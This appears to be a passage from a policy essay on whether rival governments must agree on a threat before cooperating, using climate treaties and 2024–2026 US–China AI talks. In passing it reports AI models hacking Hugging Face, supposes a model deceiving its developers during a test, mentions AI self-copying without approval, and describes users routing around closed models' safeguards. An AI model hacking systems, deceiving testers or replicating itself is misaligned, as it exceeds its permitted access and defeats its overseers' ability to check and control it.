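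Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that the standard models imply neither prediction, so the tests are not evidence about free riding. Na and Shin's three-country model supports their objection. Without an agreement, its countries still cut emissions by 1, 2 and 3 units, because each benefits from its own cuts, and none would change its cuts if another stopped. Together they cut 6 units, when 18 would be best for the group. This model of free riding therefore predicts unilateral action that ignores what others do. Aklin and Mildenberger answered the criticism in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), whose title gives their position. They had conceded in 2020 that much of the record fits both theories.

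Better tests use behaviour that only one of the theories can explain, such as countries doing less than their own interest requires. In 2014 Ian Parry and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund calculated what carbon price domestic benefits alone would justify in the 20 largest emitters, leaving out any benefit to the climate. The main benefit was the lives saved from air pollution by burning less coal. The average price was $57.50 a tonne, far above what most of those countries charged, and such prices would have reduced global emissions by about 11 per cent. Free riding cannot explain why governments passed up cuts that would have benefited their own people, but opposition from the industries that would have paid for them can.

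The timing of policy changes also favours the domestic explanation, because a change of government does not alter the harm a country can expect from warming. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, and raised its emissions target in 2022 after another. American policy reversed when the presidency changed parties in 2001, 2017, 2021 and 2025.

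Other evidence points towards free riding. In 2009 the EU promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, or by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It judged that they had not, and kept to 20. In its 1997 vote, the Senate also demanded reciprocity, at least in form. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, which makes little sense unless its governments worry about foreign producers who pay nothing for their emissions.

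Conditional promises may be excuses. A senator from a coal state can blame China for a vote he would have cast anyway. Ordinary voters seem to care less about reciprocity than politicians suggest. When Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer told survey respondents in the United States and China that other countries were failing to keep their promises, support for the Paris Agreement barely changed. However, the respondents were only stating an opinion and did not have to pay higher fuel bills.

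Domestic conflict explains better than free riding why countries start, stop and reverse climate policies. But free riding is still needed to explain why willing governments don't cut emissions further, since the cuts that Parry and colleagues found to be in countries' own interest would close only part of the gap. Under both explanations, a government can fully accept the science and still not act on it.

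### What the treaties changed

International efforts to limit climate change have made some progress. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, warming by 2100 was projected to reach 3 to 3.5°C, according to a UNEP press release in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Under current policies, the projection is now 2.8°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. Almost every country still belongs to the agreement, and about two thirds have submitted new pledges. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

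It is harder to say how much of this the treaties caused. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that Kyoto targets reduced a country's own emissions by about 7 per cent. They found no reduction in emissions from what its people consumed, because imports made up the difference. If they are right, Kyoto moved some emissions abroad without reducing them.

The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in little more than a decade, in large part because a German subsidy law of 2000 raised demand and Chinese factories expanded to meet it. No treaty required the law or the expansion, although the subsidies helped Germany meet its Kyoto target. China wanted an export industry and less dependence on imported fuel.

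The pledges have achieved less than the headline numbers suggest. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that the latest round had "barely moved the needle", since part of the apparent improvement came from changes in method. In a thread on the 2026 report, the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) noted that the countries on track to meet their pledges had typically chosen unambitious ones. The projection based on pledges got worse in 2026, which UNEP attributed to the American withdrawal and to revised data, according to AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The withdrawal raised projected warming by roughly a tenth of a degree, which suggests that the American pledge had made some difference, at least in the projections.

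The Paris Agreement may have helped by persuading investors that many countries would buy clean technology, but this effect is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same decade without the agreement. A reasonable guess is that the treaties account for some of the slowdown and cheap technology for more. A government that doubts climate science can still build solar farms because the electricity is cheap, which reduces the danger without consensus or cooperation.

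### Washington and Beijing since 2014

The two largest emitters have started and stopped cooperating several times since 2014. Scientists only became more certain about the cause of warming over those years, so their conclusions cannot explain why cooperation started and stopped.

| Date | What happened | Did both leaders accept the science? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announce climate targets together | Yes |
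| September 2016 | Both countries formally join the Paris Agreement on the same day | Yes |
| June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave | No |
| 2021 | Envoys issue joint statements in April and November | Yes |
| August 2022 | China suspends climate talks over Taiwan | Yes |
| November 2023 | A joint statement promises more renewable power and action on methane | Yes |
| January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal | No |

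Obama and Xi had also both accepted the science in 2009, when Xi was vice-president, but their governments clashed at Copenhagen over outside checks on China's emissions. By 2014 their interests had moved closer. Smog in Beijing had become a political embarrassment, and in March 2014 the Chinese premier declared war on pollution. China also had a large solar industry to support. Obama could not get a climate law through Congress and needed a foreign success to justify regulating power plants by executive action.

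The 2014 announcement by the United States and China required little of either country beyond its existing plans. The United States pledged to cut emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025, and China pledged that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, with neither pledge depending on the other. The announcement still mattered, because each country had for years used the other as its best excuse for doing nothing, and it made the Paris Agreement much easier to negotiate. The United States then missed its target. In 2025 its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, the largest increase of any country, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered.

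The precondition thesis could explain why cooperation between the United States and China broke down in 2017 and 2025, under a US president who rejected the science. Scientists still agreed about the threat, but the two governments no longer did. The break of August 2022 is harder to explain this way, because Presidents Biden and Xi both accepted the IPCC's findings. China suspended the talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed that November after the two presidents met, although neither government had changed its mind about the climate.

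### Sufficient, but for what?

Climate change shows that consensus, whether among scientists or among governments, is not enough to produce cooperation on the scale of the danger. Emissions kept rising through decades in which governments approved the IPCC's summaries. Nearly every state nonetheless joined the 1992 convention and the Paris Agreement.

At Cancún in 2010, the members of the climate convention jointly declared that warming should stay below 2°C and that this would require deep cuts in emissions. Estimates of the economic damage from warming vary enormously, and someone who believes that consensus is sufficient for cooperation might argue that governments never agreed on how serious the danger is. But if agreement on a limit and a cause does not count as a shared assessment, it is hard to think of a danger on which rival governments have ever had one.

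Governments mostly agreed about climate change, so their weak cooperation is consistent with the claim that consensus is necessary. The closest thing to a counterexample is the 1992 climate convention, which governments signed when the IPCC still thought the observed warming might be natural. But scientists already agreed that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, and the convention didn't require any country to cut emissions.

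## American and Chinese talks on AI since 2024

Although the United States and China have approved the same summaries of climate science, they have never agreed on what makes AI dangerous. They have still held talks on AI since May 2024, with a gap of about two years. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, and in November their presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. These talks test the precondition thesis, but their outcome is not yet known.

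### What the two governments wrote down

| Meeting | What both governments put in writing | What one side wrote or officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views on the risks of AI | An American complaint about Chinese misuse of AI; a Chinese complaint about American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing on how either side would show this |
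| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | An American statement that both leaders would say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military AI | An American report that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions |

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In its summary, the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

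The two governments also sent different kinds of officials. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks, and that Washington saw them as a way to manage a security risk.

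In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, since the Pentagon had made the same commitment in 2022, and there is no sign that China had planned to hand the decision to a machine. Asia Society, writing before the new dialogue began, called the affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

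The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed in 2025. Officials restarted the process after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, he and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In September, shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

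Xi's visit ended on 25 September, and the White House released a fact sheet that night. It described a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", meaning super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next day, China's State Council published almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints the two versions together. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November.

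The two governments disagreed about what their dialogue on AI might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

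After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In a television interview the next day, Bessent gave the fullest account of an agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the rule more narrowly, as covering only "major" military operations. Some air-defence systems can fire at incoming rockets without waiting for an operator, which the broad rule would forbid but the narrow one probably would not.

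Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", without mentioning weapons or armies, and Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

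### What the leaders said about the danger

On 14 September 2026, eleven days before the White House announced the dialogue, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to AP. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Two days later, with Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Roytburg reports that a few hours later Xi stood beside Trump and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

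Trump then softened his tone. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

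The order of events matters for the precondition thesis. Bessent proposed the notification system, and the governments announced their channel, while Trump was publicly dismissing the gravest version of the danger. His more favourable remarks about guardrails came weeks later. If his public statements reflected his beliefs, the two governments took a first step together without sharing an assessment of the threat. But Trump could have been worried in private, or could have left the matter to Bessent, who was worried.

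Xi's position is also ambiguous, because "human control" can mean that a general approves each strike, that engineers can switch a system off, or that the Communist Party supervises the companies. A government with any of these concerns can use the phrase. It describes an outcome to avoid without identifying the cause, as did Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war must never be fought.

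Each government also treats the other's conduct as part of the danger. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Beijing has objected to such limits since the Geneva talks.

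Scientists have come closer to agreement than their governments have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China signed a statement proposing limits for all AI systems, such as not copying themselves without human approval. The signatories look like one of Haas's epistemic communities, since they share causal beliefs and a policy aim. But other prominent researchers think such fears are exaggerated, so the field has far less consensus than climate science does.

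### Whether this counts as cooperation

The talks have produced little at any of the three levels of cooperation. The governments have published parallel statements but signed no treaty. Compliance is hard to judge because they have made few promises that anyone could check. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other. There is no evidence yet that the talks have reduced any danger.

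By this standard, the talks amount to even less cooperation than the 1979 convention on air pollution, which was at least a signed treaty. They show that rivals who assess a danger differently can still discuss it. They don't refute the strong form of the thesis that rivals must agree on a threat before they cooperate against it, because neither side has given up anything it wanted.

The case would become a real counterexample to the thesis if the two governments accepted burdensome limits while still disagreeing about the danger. If they agreed on the danger first and only then accepted such limits, the thesis would gain some support, though other things might explain the change. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As in the Reagan years, much depends on the two leaders, and the lapse of the Geneva channel shows how easily a change of government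 can undo a previous leader's arrangements.

A more favourable reading is that the content of the first meetings matters less than whether officials know whom to call. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit for setting up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating, although it brought no major breakthrough. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The joint monitoring of acid rain, which began years before the strictest cuts, supports this reading. But the Soviet Union and the United States kept building weapons during decades of talks about them.

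### Where analysts would start

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, draw on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that governments need a shared understanding of AI's risks before they can agree to limit them. An essay from the University of California San Diego similarly argues for research cooperation, which could give the United States and China that understanding.

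Nuclear history partly supports this view, since the scientists' agreement of 1958 opened the way to test-ban talks. But the scientists' agreement of 1946 led to nothing, and the missile-defence treaty of 1972 did not depend on a shared view of the danger. Joint research can therefore help start negotiations, but waiting for it is a poor reason to delay them.

Other analysts would begin with narrow issues where the two countries' interests already overlap. The newsletter ChinaTalk has published this argument. In a January 2024 Brookings article, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass advised officials preparing for the Geneva talks to focus on what was achievable. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

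Ben Bucknall and colleagues took up the technical side of this approach in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They asked whether joint work in a given field might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give one side a chance to harm the other. They judged that research on verification methods and shared protocols might be suitable. This test differs from asking what the governments believe. Countries that disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control could still gain from a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing. Studying together how a model might design a virus could be unwise even if both countries feared AI-designed viruses.

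A weakness of starting with narrow matters is that agreement on them may change nothing. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was easy to accept because neither government had to alter its plans. Success on such questions doesn't show that the two governments could agree on a limit that required them to give up something they wanted.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offer a third approach in *Bridging the gap* (2021), which applies Sunstein's idea of the incompletely theorised agreement to AI policy. The paper concerns two groups of researchers who often argued over which problem deserved attention. One group worried about harms that AI already causes, such as unfair decisions, and the other about the risks of much more powerful systems. Stix and Maas proposed that both groups support the same policies, such as protecting public debate from manipulation by AI, for different reasons. They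 also warned that such agreements can be brittle, because people who never agreed on their reasons may stop agreeing on policy when circumstances change.

The idea applies only partly to governments. Beijing could attend a dialogue to steady relations and Washington could attend to manage a security risk. But the researchers Stix and Maas wrote about had no reason to fear that the other group was secretly preparing to harm them. Governments do, so they need verification as well as a text that suits both. The brittleness of such an agreement is also a larger problem between rivals, since a government that accepts a limit only because it is behind will want to leave once it has caught up.

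### How much agreement each measure needs

These positions conflict less if they apply to different measures, because two governments need to agree on much less to open a telephone line than to stop a company from training a model.

| Measure | What the governments must agree on | How one could check the other | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A misunderstanding could start a conflict | Little checking needed, but someone must answer | The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 |
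| Exchange of incident reports | Which events count and how much to reveal | Difficult when an incident stays inside one company | Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Shared testing methods | How to measure a dangerous ability | Possible only with access to the other side's models | The Geneva experts' conference of 1958 |
| Limits on training | How much is too much, and who must stop | Inspection of data centres and chips | The missile treaties of 1972 and 1987 |

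A hotline could help when a malfunctioning AI system looks like a deliberate attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company's model accidentally breaks into a Chinese bank. If Washington stays silent, there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing retaliates, which would do 100 units of harm to the United States. A warning would cut the chance to 10 per cent but do 5 units of harm through embarrassment. The expected harm is 30 units for silence and 15 for a warning, so Washington should call, even if one president thinks that AI could end humanity and the other thinks the idea absurd.

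A warning helps only if the other government believes it, and a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident. If Beijing trusted Washington so little that a warning cut the chance of retaliation only to 27 per cent, the expected loss from calling would be 32, and Washington would do better to stay silent.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. That promise specified what counted as an incident, which the statements of September 2026 do not. Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments, whose officers would report an accident up the chain of command. With AI, a company may be the first to learn that its model has misbehaved, or it may not notice.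 In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that distributes AI models. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could have warned Beijing only after hearing from OpenAI.

A direct communication line also does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The September agreement included faster work on military crisis communications, which suggests that both governments knew the existing channels were inadequate.

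If the United States and China exchanged reports on AI incidents, a useful report would need to explain what failed and why, whereas a warning may need only a few words. That explanation could help the other country avoid the same fault, but it could also show it how to attack. Companies would worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. The two governments would therefore have to agree on which events to report and which details to leave out, but they would not need to agree on how serious the overall danger is.

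Reports of AI incidents would be closer to the unchecked declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention than to the shared acid rain measurements that led to stricter limits. Sulphur crossed borders, so Norway could measure what fell on its territory whatever Britain reported, but an AI model that deceives its developers during a test may leave no trace abroad. A government that hid several serious incidents and reported none could mislead its rival, much as false reports did in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' simulations.

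Governments could agree on testing methods, such as how to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, without agreeing on how likely anyone is to try. Each could then run the tests on its own country's models. Shared tests require more scientific agreement than a hotline does, but little agreement about the threat.

The 1958 agreement on detecting nuclear tests broke down once there were new data. AI changes much faster than seismology did, so a testing standard would need frequent revision, and a treaty should not fix its details. A seismograph outside the Soviet Union could detect an explosion without revealing how the bomb worked, but testers who study a model closely enough to judge its dangerous abilities may learn how to use them. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security. If each side tests only its own models, it avoids that exposure but must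 trust the other's results.

**Limits on training.** A limit on how large or capable a model may be would be the hardest of the four to agree on, and the RAND argument is strongest here, because governments would have to say where the danger begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An American order of 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶, ten times the EU figure. The EU and the United States chose different thresholds even though they are partners, and neither threshold barred anyone from training a model. Better methods also let companies get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed halved every year, a fixed limit would, after three years, allow a model that would originally have needed eight times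 as much computing as the limit permits.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, uncertainty about where the danger begins harmed cooperation most. Governments could still agree on a limit without knowing where that point is, as they did with the 50 per cent cut in the ozone treaty. But a government would hold back only if it preferred mutual restraint to racing alone, and officials who expect the winner of a race to dominate the loser would rather race. Both governments might come to prefer restraint if they believed that an uncontrollable system would also harm the country that built it. Verification could then make a deal possible.

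The two governments could also want a limit for different reasons, as American officials did in 1972. Beijing might accept one to hold back a richer rival, and Washington because it fears accidents. The American lead makes agreement harder. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, and a country that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept equal terms. American officials thought the same way about the bomb in 1946. China would probably see any limit that preserved the American lead as another form of the chip controls.

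Verification is the other obstacle. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, as they can a missile launcher, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A treaty would also be harder to verify than the complete ban of 1987, because no government proposes to ban all advanced chips, so inspectors would have to examine how owners used them. The chips may also be outside the country that uses them, a possibility that the new American rules on rented data centres take into account.

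The comparison with missiles is even weaker because private companies develop AI, whereas Washington and Moscow owned the weapons they destroyed. The ozone treaty is a better guide because it also worked by restricting private firms. Unlike DuPont, though, AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell in place of more capable models. Some have still asked for rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways to verify them, and then setting up a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that well-funded companies like theirs could most easily meet strict testing requirements, so their support for rules isn't purely about safety.

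Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the same meeting that the bigger risk was control of AI by a few companies and countries. He said that when his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an openly available Chinese model instead. Openly available models would be especially hard to bring under a treaty, because nobody can count the copies the way inspectors could count missiles, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it and train it further.
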